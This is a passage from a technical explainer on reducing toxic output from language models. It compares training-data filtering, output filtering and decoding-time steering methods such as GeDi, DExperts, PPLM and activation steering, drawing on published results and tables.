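| Inverse: score below 0.06 | 92% | 0.88 | 0.50 | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Stricter filtering reduced toxic generation but made the models worse at the other two tasks. Toxicity detection declined much more on some test sets than on others, which the average does not show. With the strictest filter, AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) fell by less than two points on two of the test sets. On the two from DynaHate, a collection of examples written to fool classifiers, it fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. A model that has seen little toxic text can still learn to recognise typical cases from labelled examples, but has much more trouble with difficult ones.

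This is a practical problem because content moderators also use language models to find abuse. A company that filters its training data heavily may get a model that rarely insults anyone but is worse at noticing when a user does. The extra training on labelled examples did not make up for the difference.

The losses in question answering are smaller and harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they might result from having less training data overall. But the kind of text removed seems to matter as well as the amount. Question answering improved by 1.7% when the inverse filter removed 8% of the data, but fell by 0.7% when the ordinary filter at 0.9 removed only 5%.

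One possible reason is that removing documents with high toxicity scores also removes long, well-edited prose. In C4, these documents were about two and a half times as long as average, and a separate classifier rated them higher in quality than documents with low toxicity scores. In the Pile, books had high quality ratings but also more profanity and sexual content than the other sources.

The differences of one or two per cent may be noise, because the researchers trained each model only once. Results on the Pile give an idea of the noise. The toxicity probability after toxic prompts was 0.80 with a threshold of 0.9, 0.83 with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5, and 0.79 with a threshold of 0.3. The unfiltered model scored 0.89, so the strictest filter reduced toxicity much less than on C4, although it removed 40% of the Pile. After non-toxic prompts, the probability fell more steadily, from 0.44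 to 0.31. Toxicity detection declined on both corpora, so that finding is more convincing than any single number.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that the right filter depends on what the model is for. They recommend an inverse filter for a model meant to detect toxic text. More generally, they suggest that developers prioritize detection when choosing training data, because other methods can reduce toxic generation later.

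### Why thresholds don't transfer between studies

Longpre and colleagues removed 39% of C4 with a threshold of 0.3, while Welbl and colleagues removed only 15% with a threshold of 0.2, even though a lower threshold is stricter. The share of text scoring above 0.5 was 24% in the first study and 0.6% in the second.

The word list explains some of this, but not all of it, because the DeepMind team used the standard version of C4, from which its makers had removed documents with listed words. If the percentages count documents, the list removes 21% of the unfiltered corpus. Even if all of those documents had scored above 0.5, about 3% of the corpus would still be above that level.

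The scores also differ at the low end of the scale. In the DeepMind study, 22% of documents scored no more than 0.05, but only 8% of the data in the later study scored below 0.06. Neither paper explains the gap. A different version of the classifier, or a different way of submitting long documents to it, could shift the whole scale.

The studies' results agree more closely when compared by the share of data removed than by the threshold. Welbl and colleagues removed 43% of their documents at a threshold of 0.1 and got toxicity probabilities of 0.56 and 0.20. Longpre and colleagues removed 39% at 0.3 and got 0.55 and 0.20. The match is partly luck, since the sampling methods and corpora differed. Still, anyone using a published threshold should first check how much of their own corpus it would remove.

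### Filtering in recent models

By 2023 developers were filtering web text in several ways. Google used the word list for T5 and safety classifiers for its chatbot model LaMDA, while DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch filter for Gopher and Chinchilla. Longpre and colleagues list no toxicity filter for GPT-3, PaLM or LLaMA. Their developers relied on quality classifiers, which keep web pages that resemble sources such as Wikipedia or books.

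Quality filtering is a poor substitute for toxicity filtering, and the same set of experiments showed no sign that it made the models less toxic. Removing low-quality text from C4 raised the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts from 0.42 to between 0.44 and 0.46. Removing the highest-quality text also raised it to 0.44, so the amount of high-quality text can't fully explain the increases. Each setting had only one model, so the unfiltered model may have scored low by chance.

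A more recent example is Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages. The developers filtered the training data for toxicity in nine of those languages, including English, Chinese, French and Polish.

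Each language had its own classifier. An existing multilingual model turns a document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small neural network uses those numbers to predict whether the document is toxic. The network's training examples came mainly from a dataset with labels for five kinds of harm: bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, as well as violence and abuse. A document with a positive score for any of these counted as toxic. Perspective defines toxicity differently, in terms of rudeness and whether people would leave a discussion.

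Hernández-Cano and colleagues then removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. Removing a fixed share avoids the problem that the same threshold can mean different things on different corpora. It also suits these classifiers because their training examples were half toxic and half harmless, so a raw score of 0.5 is not very informative for ordinary web text. Developers also know in advance how much data they will lose.

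The disadvantage is that the 5% is fixed regardless of how much of the text is toxic. If 1% of the documents in one language are toxic, at least four-fifths of those the filter removes are harmless. If 10% are toxic in another language, at least half of the toxic documents remain. The same rule can therefore leave some languages with more toxic text than others.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages from the filter, because they considered these sufficiently filtered already. One of those collections supplied the English web text for the first third of the 70-billion-parameter model's training. So for a large part of the English data, they relied on a filter for educational value to keep toxic text out. They warn in a safety notice that the models may still generate toxic output.

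Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared unfiltered text from Common Crawl, the public web archive used to build C4 and many other corpora, with five filtered versions, none of which used a toxicity filter. The filters removed pages that weren't in English, were repetitive or lacked common English words, or applied a series of such rules. The strictest kept only 2.1% of the text.

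The researchers trained models of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on a sample of about 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. They measured loss on three collections of cleaner text. Small models did better with filtered data, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any of the filtered versions. Large models could also learn from pages whose words had been shuffled, perhaps because the pages still showed which words tend to occur together.

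Unfiltered data has the advantage when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. The models were trained on the same sample many times, and a filtered sample runs out of new material sooner. This helps explain why Longpre and colleagues, whose models had a much larger supply of text, found that quality filtering improved them. For the whole of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text could overtake one standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. By their formula for compute, that is about 160,000 times what the larger Apertus model needed.

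A developer who deletes 78% of a corpus to remove the toxic 0.6% also discards a great deal of harmless text that a large model could have learned from. The study therefore makes very broad filters harder to justify as models grow. It doesn't show that toxic documents are harmless to keep, because a model can have a very low loss and still write abusive text.

### Filtering the output

Output filtering selects from what a model generates, without changing the model or its training data. Welbl and colleagues used a second classifier to choose among several continuations of the same prompt. To build it, they trained BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on a public set of online comments to predict the fraction of annotators who had called each comment toxic. They avoided Perspective API here so that the same classifier would not both select the output and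 score it.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model writes a continuation.
2. BERT scores it. If the score is below 0.01, the program returns that continuation and stops.
3. Otherwise the model writes another one, up to a maximum of *K* = 4.
4. If none of the four scores below 0.01, the program returns the one with the lowest score.

The maximum keeps the program from sampling for a very long time when the model almost always responds to a prompt with abuse. Setting *K* to four was a compromise with the available computing power, and a larger *K* would filter more strongly.

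Suppose that a fraction *q* of the model's continuations of some prompt are toxic, and that the classifier never makes a mistake. The program then returns a toxic text only if all four attempts are toxic. Since the attempts are independent, the chance of this is

$$q \times q \times q \times q = q^4.$$

If *q* is 0.1, the toxic rate falls from one in ten to one in 10,000. The extra work is small because the first attempt is usually acceptable. The average number of attempts is $1 + q + q^2 + q^3$, or about 1.11.

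The filter reduced the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.31 after toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.05 after non-toxic ones. These are good results, but a perfect filter would do much better. If every non-toxic prompt had the same toxic rate, 2.3%, a perfect filter would reduce the toxicity probability after those prompts to about 0.000007.

Part of the shortfall comes from differences between prompts. Raising *q* to the fourth power helps much more when *q* is small than when it is large. If half of a prompt's continuations are toxic, a perfect filter still returns a toxic one 6% of the time. The benchmark draws 25 filtered continuations, so the chance that at least one is toxic is 80%. At *q* = 0.9, the filter returns a toxic continuation 66% of the time, and at least one of the 25 is almost certain to be toxic. Toxic prompts are more likely to have such high rates, which fits the much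 weaker result for them.

Classifier errors also raise the toxic rate. If *q* is 0.1 again but the classifier misses one toxic text in ten, one attempt in a hundred is both toxic and accepted. The final toxic rate is about 1.1%, over a hundred times the rate with a perfect classifier. Increasing *K* would hardly reduce it, since the classifier has approved almost all of the remaining toxic texts.

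The very low cutoff of 0.01 reduces such misses, because the program accepts only texts that BERT scores as almost certainly harmless. However, the program also rejects many harmless texts and has to generate more. If BERT tends to give higher scores to harmless text about some group, the program will tend to replace it with text about something else.

Finally, some apparent failures are disagreements between two classifiers. The filter uses BERT to select text, but the toxicity scores come from Perspective, so a harmless sentence that only Perspective scores as toxic counts against the filter. The published figures don't show how much each of these causes contributes.

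### Combining the two filters

These are the toxicity probabilities that Welbl and colleagues found with and without output filtering:

| Training documents removed | Toxic prompts, no output filter | Toxic prompts, with output filter | Non-toxic prompts, no output filter | Non-toxic prompts, with output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Score above 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
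| Score above 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Score above 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Combining training-set filtering with output filtering may work so well because a small drop in the toxic rate of each attempt greatly reduces the chance that every attempt is toxic. If training-set filtering halves the toxic rate $q$ for some prompt from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance that all four attempts are toxic, $q^4$, falls from 0.0625 to 0.0039, a sixteenth of what it was.

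When the output is also filtered, most of the added benefit of filtering the training data comes from the loosest filter. It removes 15% of the documents and lowers the toxicity probability after toxic prompts from 0.31 to 0.16. Removing a further 63% of the corpus lowers it to 0.08, but after non-toxic prompts the probability falls only from 0.02 to 0.01. At such low levels, much of the remaining toxicity score may be classifier error, so a developer who already filters the output has little reason, based on these scores, to choose the strictest training filter.

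In this table, output filtering alone beats even the strictest training filter alone, but that ranking depends on the length of the text. When Welbl and colleagues reran the test with continuations of up to 100 tokens, the strictest training filter did better after toxic prompts, scoring 0.24 against 0.29 for output filtering. Output filtering stayed slightly ahead after non-toxic prompts, at 0.02 against 0.04. Combining the two was still best, scoring 0.05 after toxic prompts and less than 0.01 after non-toxic ones. The evidence that the filters work better together is therefore stronger than the evidence that either is better alone.

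### What each method costs to run

Most of the work of filtering a training set happens before anyone uses the model. At a tenth of a second per request, scoring C4's 365 million documents one at a time would take about 14 months, so researchers have to send many requests at once. Welbl and colleagues then needed about five days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips to train each new model. They trained for the same number of steps on the smaller corpora as on the full one, so having less data did not shorten training. For a developer who was going to train a model anyway, scoring the documents is the only extra work, and the finished model generates text as quickly as any other of its size.

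Further training takes much less computation. Gehman and colleagues did most of theirs on a single graphics card, although the version of GPT-2 they used had only 124 million parameters. A blocklist takes almost no computation, because the program only has to compare the next token with a list.

Output filtering works with an existing model, but it adds computation to every answer because the program generates up to four continuations and runs the classifier on each one. The program also has to finish a continuation before it can accept it, so a reader can't see the words as the model produces them. Because the filter is separate from the model, someone who downloads an open model such as Apertus can run it without any output filter. The effects of training-set filtering, however, remain in the model's parameters, at least until someone trains it further.

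Output filtering is much faster than PPLM. Based on Gehman and colleagues' timings, generating four plain GPT-2 continuations would take about 0.8 seconds, not counting the classifier, while generating one with PPLM takes 14 seconds.

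## Steering the model while it generates

Steering acts each time the model picks a token, so unlike with output filtering, a reader can see the words as they appear. Some methods adjust the next-token probabilities after the model computes them. Others change the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute to produce those probabilities.

### Vocabulary shifting

The last thing a language model computes for each token in its vocabulary is a score called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

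$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding *b* to a token's logit multiplies its probability by $e^b$ before the rescaling. Subtracting 1 leaves about 37% of the original probability, and subtracting 3 leaves about 5%.

Vocabulary shifting gives every token a fixed bonus or penalty. Gehman and colleagues, who tested it on GPT-2, changed the logits to

$$z' = z + \beta\, W\!\cdot t,$$

where *W* holds each token's associations with toxic and non-toxic text, *t* represents the wanted quality, and β sets the strength. They learned the associations from documents labelled toxic or non-toxic and set β to 3. The toxicity probability fell from 0.88 to 0.80 after toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.39 after non-toxic ones, about the same as with a list of banned words.

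The bonus doesn't change with context, which is a weakness. "Shoot" gets the same adjustment in a photography lesson as in a threat, so a penalty large enough to prevent the threat would also suppress the word in the lesson.

### GeDi

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, made the adjustment depend on the text so far. For each candidate token, their method estimates the probability that the text would be non-toxic with that token added. An ordinary classifier would have to run once per candidate, or tens of thousands of times per token generated, whereas GeDi needs only two runs of a smaller language model. This model is trained on comments that each begin with a code marking them as toxic or non-toxic. At every step it predicts the next token once with each code, and Bayes' rule converts the two predictions into a class probability for every candidate.

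Suppose the two classes are equally likely to begin with, and a first word has a probability of 0.08 after the toxic code and 0.02 after the non-toxic code. The probability that a text starting with this word is non-toxic is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 0.2.

GeDi multiplies the main model's probability for the token by this class probability, raised to a power *w*:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; P_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P_\theta(c \mid x_t, x_{<t})^{\,w}$$

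Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ is the candidate token and *c* is the class "non-toxic". The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger *w* steers more strongly.

In the following invented example, the next word could be a neutral word, a word for a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", or an insult. The classifier gives the neutral word a high probability of being non-toxic and the insult a low one, but gives the word for a social group only 0.60.

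| Next word | Original probability | Probability of "non-toxic" | After steering, *w* = 1 | After steering, *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.776 | 0.938 |
| Identity word | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.204 | 0.062 |
| Insult | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.00003 |

With *w* = 1, the insult loses most of its probability and the identity word loses about a fifth. Raising *w* to 4 lowers the insult's probability by only another 0.02, because little is left, but lowers the identity word's by 0.14. So the increase mostly suppresses a word that may be harmless. The same would happen to any word that the classifier gives an intermediate toxicity score, including a word from a dialect it classifies poorly.

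Krause and colleagues used *w* = 30. This is less extreme than the example suggests, because their method computes the class probability from the whole text so far and divides the evidence by the number of tokens. A single word late in a text therefore changes the class probability only a little, so the exponent must be large to produce a noticeable penalty.

They also added a filter that ranks the candidates by their probability of being non-toxic and keeps them from the top down until together they hold at least 20% of the steered probability. It also keeps any other token whose probability of being non-toxic is above a cutoff, 0.97 for their main detoxification model. In the example, the neutral word reaches 20% by itself and the identity word is below the cutoff, so the filter would remove the identity word even with *w* = 1.

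Krause and colleagues' first version for detoxification sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. They think this happened because the classifier couldn't give a high probability that a text was non-toxic until the text had ended, which favored ending early. They fixed this by having the classifier start with a higher probability that the text was non-toxic.

Human raters then scored 100 texts from each model, written in response to the openings of comments that were likely to provoke aggression without being clearly toxic themselves. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), the average fell from 1.45 for the largest GPT-2 to 1.17 with GeDi. Ratings of linguistic quality rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. All the models picked the most probable token at every step, with a penalty for repetition, so these ratings don't show how GeDi affects text sampled at random. Because people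 rated each text separately, the ratings also can't show whether the model has begun to avoid certain words.

### DExperts and self-debiasing

DExperts compares the predictions of two extra language models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic. They trained an "expert" on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic. At each step the program adds the difference between the two models' logits to those of the main model:

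$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

The expert's logits are $z_t^{+}$, the anti-expert's are $z_t^{-}$, and α is the strength. In terms of probabilities, this is the same as

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If the expert gives a word a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.04, the ratio is one half. With α = 2, the value used for detoxification, the word keeps a quarter of its original weight. A word with a ratio of two has its weight multiplied by four. GeDi's factor can't exceed 1, so GeDi can't favour words typical of polite comments as strongly.

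The expert is important because both extra models were trained on online comments. Both give high probability to the vocabulary and style of those comments, and the subtraction cancels what they have in common. When Liu and colleagues used only the anti-expert, with the main model in place of the expert, toxicity still fell, but the text became less fluent and less varied. However, the subtraction can't cancel words that are more common in the toxic comments, and Welbl and colleagues mention earlier research that found identity terms to be more common in such comments.

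The program first applies nucleus sampling to the main model's probabilities to remove unlikely tokens. The other two models can then only rerank the tokens that remain.

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but used only 1,000 prompts for PPLM. The perplexity column shows how poorly a larger GPT-2 predicted the generated text, which is a rough indication of fluency.

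| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 25 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 33 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.36 | 31 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.22 | 60 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.19 | 52 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small extra models | 0.12 | 38 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large extra models | 0.13 | 32 | 0.33 |

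DExperts had the lowest toxicity, and with large extra models its perplexity was about the same as with further training. Small extra models, with 124 million parameters each, reduced toxicity just as much but made the text less fluent. GeDi's perplexity is surprisingly high given the good quality ratings in its own paper. This may be because Liu and colleagues sampled differently, drawing tokens at random.

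People also compared pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from plain GPT-2. They rated DExperts less toxic ten percentage points more often than they rated GPT-2 less toxic, and found the two about equally fluent. The difference looks modest beside the fall from 0.52 to 0.13, but that fall was measured on the worst of 25 continuations. The raters saw only one from each model, so many of the pairs probably contained two harmless texts.

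Because DExperts only needs the main model's output, it also works on models that outsiders can't download. OpenAI's programming interface for GPT-3 provided the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, which was enough to reduce the toxicity probability of Ada, a version of GPT-3, from 0.52 to 0.11. After about three minutes of training on some 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text, the extra models reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did. A developer could therefore make an anti-expert for a particular kind of abuse with little data. But someone could just as easily reverse the sign of α to produce abuse, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

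Self-debiasing, which Timo Schick and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the anti-expert with what the model itself has learned about toxic language. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as prompting the model to write toxic text and then suppressing the resulting token probabilities. If an insult becomes much more likely under the toxic prompt, the program makes it less likely in the real continuation. The method needs no labelled comments or second model, but it depends on how well the model recognises toxicity. A model trained on heavily filtered data might do badly, since Longpre and colleagues found that such models are worse at detecting toxic text.

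### PPLM

PPLM works on the activations inside the model. Before it can steer, someone has to train a linear classifier, which predicts toxicity from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Generation then goes as follows:

1. The model reads the text so far and computes its activations and its prediction for the next token.
2. The classifier estimates from the activations how toxic the text is.
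3. The program calculates the gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change to the activations would lower the estimate fastest, and moves them a short way in that direction.
4. A penalty limits the change. It grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new prediction for the next token has moved from the original one.
5. After several such updates, typically ten, the program draws a token from the new prediction and starts again for the next one.

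Without the penalty, the program could get a good score from the classifier by pushing the activations into a state that no normal text produces, and the sentence would become incoherent. The classifier is also far from perfect. The one Welbl and colleagues trained for their model had an F1 score of 0.78 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that get flagged.

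PPLM is very slow because each of its repeated updates requires a forward pass through the model and a backward pass to find the gradient. It took about 70 times as long as plain GPT-2 in a test by Gehman and colleagues, 50 times in one by Krause and colleagues, and 270 times in one by Liu and colleagues, who used different hardware and versions of GPT-2.

PPLM's effect on toxicity varies just as widely. Gehman and colleagues and the DeepMind team both found clear reductions after non-toxic prompts, but Liu and colleagues found almost none, from 0.520 to 0.518. Liu and colleagues tuned the step size and number of updates on only twenty prompts, and they used nucleus sampling, whereas Gehman and colleagues restricted PPLM to the ten most probable tokens. Any of these differences could have affected the result. PPLM is hard to rely on if its effect can disappear under a new set-up, especially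 when each test takes so long to run.

PPLM can also reduce the quality of the text. When Liu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 write more positively, average perplexity rose from 29 to 142. They traced the rise to occasional continuations with extremely high perplexity, which suggests that the model sometimes produced incoherent text.

Welbl and colleagues tested whether PPLM adds anything to their two filters:

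| Other remedies | Toxic prompts, without PPLM | Toxic prompts, with PPLM | Non-toxic prompts, without PPLM | Non-toxic prompts, with PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Steering helped a little when combined with either filter alone, but with both filters in place the toxicity probability did not change. Expected maximum toxicity fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25 after toxic prompts. For a developer who already uses both filters, that is a small benefit for such a large increase in computation.

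### Activation steering

Activation steering avoids the repeated gradient calculations by finding a direction in advance and adding it to the activations during generation. In its simplest form,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where *h* is an activation at some layer, *v* is the direction and α is the strength. A common way to find *v* is to run the model on toxic texts and comparable non-toxic ones, average the activations for each group, and take the difference. The only extra work during generation is an addition.

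The researcher has to decide where to add the direction. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, steer selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For a chosen head with output *z*, the change is

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma\, v,$$

where σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary. Scaling by σ means that a given α pushes every head by an amount that suits its usual range. They calculated *v* from pairs of sentences with roughly the same meaning, one toxic and one not, so that it would reflect the toxicity and not the subject.

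An older method, inference-time intervention, picks the attention heads from which a linear classifier can best predict toxicity. A head may contain information about toxicity without influencing what the model writes, so Wang and colleagues instead estimate how far each head's activity is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. Their estimate depends on a statistical model of influences that the heads share, such as the prompt's topic, and they don't claim to have fully identified cause and effect.

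The ParaDetox dataset pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites by people. On this dataset, the new choice of attention heads lowered the average toxicity score from the open classifier Detoxify by 0.01 to 0.05 more than the older choice did, depending on the model. For two of the four models, a difference of about 0.01 is smaller than the variation between the two halves of the data. Steering strength affected the scores much more than the choice of heads did.

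### Strength and fluency

Wang and colleagues varied both α and the number of heads on ParaDetox. Their fluency scores come from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which rated the text on a three-point scale that evidently runs from 0 to 2. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B and some of those for Mistral-7B, two open models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Heads steered | Strength α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
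|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 5 | 0.386 | 13.3 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 10 | 0.298 | 14.5 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | None | – | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
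| Mistral-7B | 5 | 5 | 0.248 | 10.5 | 1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

At a steering strength of 5, LLaMA's toxicity falls by up to a third, while its perplexity barely changes and its fluency rating drops a little. At a strength of 10, the text is still reasonable with 18 heads but gets much worse with 36. With 72 heads, toxicity almost disappears, but the fluency rating of 0.45 suggests that much of the text no longer makes sense. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag nonsense, so the near-zero score doesn't show that steering detoxified the model successfully.

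The strength at which steering ruins the text differs between models. With 18 heads, a strength of 5 ruins Mistral's text but not LLaMA's. Increasing the strength also doesn't always reduce toxicity. On Qwen-7B with 72 heads, doubling it raised the toxicity score from 0.411 to 0.439. A developer therefore has to repeat the sweep of strengths for each model.

Two people also judged a sample of texts from LLaMA, with 36 heads and a strength of 5, without knowing which method had produced each text. The share they considered toxic fell from 24.0% to 18.4%, and their fluency rating fell from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2. The direction agrees with the automatic scores, but there were at most 60 texts per method, so the drop in toxicity is a difference of three or four texts.

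Eshraghi and colleagues found a similar breaking point when they chose the direction differently. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They combined the ten features that were most active on toxic prompts compared with harmless ones into one direction at a single layer. On both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2 2B, the effect grew with strength and then levelled off. Perplexity stayed stable at first, then rose steeply along with repetition. They set the strength just below that rise, at α = 2 for LLaMA and α = 35 for Gemma. The values differ so much because the formula doesn't adjust for the size of a model's activations.

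The method also uses three safeguards to keep the text fluent. The first rescales the steered activation to its original length, so that steering changes only its direction. The second limits how far the activation can go along the steering direction. The third makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. On part of the toxicity test with Gemma, the three together reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third.

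The experiment switched all three safeguards on or off together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rescaling. The repetition penalty would reduce repetition by itself. Eshraghi and colleagues argue that the safeguards don't weaken the steering, because the same intervention was applied in both conditions. But rescaling and limiting both change the activation after the intervention, and the comparison includes no toxicity scores, so they may still weaken the steering.

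### Steering only where it is needed

Most activation steering changes every token, although few tokens in a text are at risk of becoming toxic. Eshraghi and colleagues tested a very simple alternative in which a random draw decides, separately for each token, whether to steer. These are the results for Gemma-2 2B, where the reduction is the fall in a classifier's toxicity score compared with no steering:

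| Chance of steering each token | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 |

Steering half of the tokens achieves 90% of the toxicity reduction from steering nine-tenths of them. One likely reason is that each steered token becomes context for later ones, making them less likely to be toxic. Perplexity and repetition rise with the share of steered tokens, so steering more than half makes the text less fluent for little further reduction in toxicity. On both models, steering half of the tokens or fewer also worked better than a long written instruction never to produce toxic text.

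Steering can remove other content along with profanity. In one example, the unsteered model continued a frustrated, profane chat message and ended with a swear word and the statement that the writer was depressed. The steered versions ended with "im so tired of this" instead. The toxicity score fell from 0.17 to about 0.0001, but the steered versions no longer mentioned depression.

A more selective approach is to steer only when the text shows signs of toxicity. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, attach a gate to each steered layer:

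$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

*T* is any existing steering method, and *g* is a small classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the activation comes from toxic text. The activation stays almost unchanged when *g* is near 0 and gets nearly the full steering change when *g* is near 1. Training the classifiers took only 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones.

To compare methods fairly, they gave each one the same budget. Perplexity on human-written Wikipedia sentences could rise by at most 5%, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, could fall by at most 3%. Within those limits they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity. These are the results for contrastive activation addition, which adds a fixed direction as described above:

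| Model | Toxicity, no steering | Toxicity, every token steered | Toxicity, with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gate reduced toxicity further in all three models without a larger loss of quality. On the larger Qwen model, MMLU accuracy was 74.2% without steering, 73.1% with uniform steering and 73.0% with the gate.

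To show the damage that uniform steering can do, they steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Given the unrelated opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the uniformly steered model began writing about computer code. With the gate, it continued the story, even when the steering was twice as strong. The gate depends on its classifier, though, so it will also steer harmless text that the classifier mistakes for toxic.

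Wang and colleagues adapted the steering direction to each input, instead of the strength, by averaging over the 256 training examples most similar to it. On another dataset, their method lowered LLaMA's toxicity score only from 0.183 to 0.173, while perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering one behaviour may change others, even if the model still writes fluently and scores well on tests. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, from explaining things in depth to detecting harmful intent, and tested three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They found directions that reliably changed the intended behaviour for 47 to 52 of the 67, depending on the model.

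The researchers steered each model along each of these directions at five strengths, on prompts that included coding problems, angry customer messages and borderline harmful requests. Another language model then rated every response, about 128,000 per model, from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. The researchers used only strengths at which the text did not degenerate, so a fluency check would miss these side effects.

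Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the strongest tenth exceeded 0.76 points on the two larger models. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the effects don't come merely from disturbing the activations.

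A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation. Many directions make the model either more elaborate, with longer explanations and more initiative, or more terse. This matters for detoxification because a terser model has fewer opportunities to write something offensive, so its toxicity score could fall for that reason alone. But the study covers steering in general, so a developer can't use its averages to determine how large the side effects of a particular detoxification direction would be.

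Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering directions predicts side effects poorly, with even the best measure explaining at most 23% of the variation. Side effects often depend on which of the two directions is used, which a similarity score can't capture. In the 4-billion-parameter model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

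Their own forecasting method estimates how a push at one layer would change the activations a few layers later, and how classifiers trained on unsteered text would score those changed activations. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, it correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. That is accurate enough to help a developer choose which behaviours to test first, although roughly a quarter to a third of those forecasts would still be wrong.

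## Where automatic scores and human judgement part

Low toxicity scores are only useful if people also find the text less toxic. Welbl and colleagues tested whether people did by having them rate text from an unmodified model and seven detoxified versions.

### The human study

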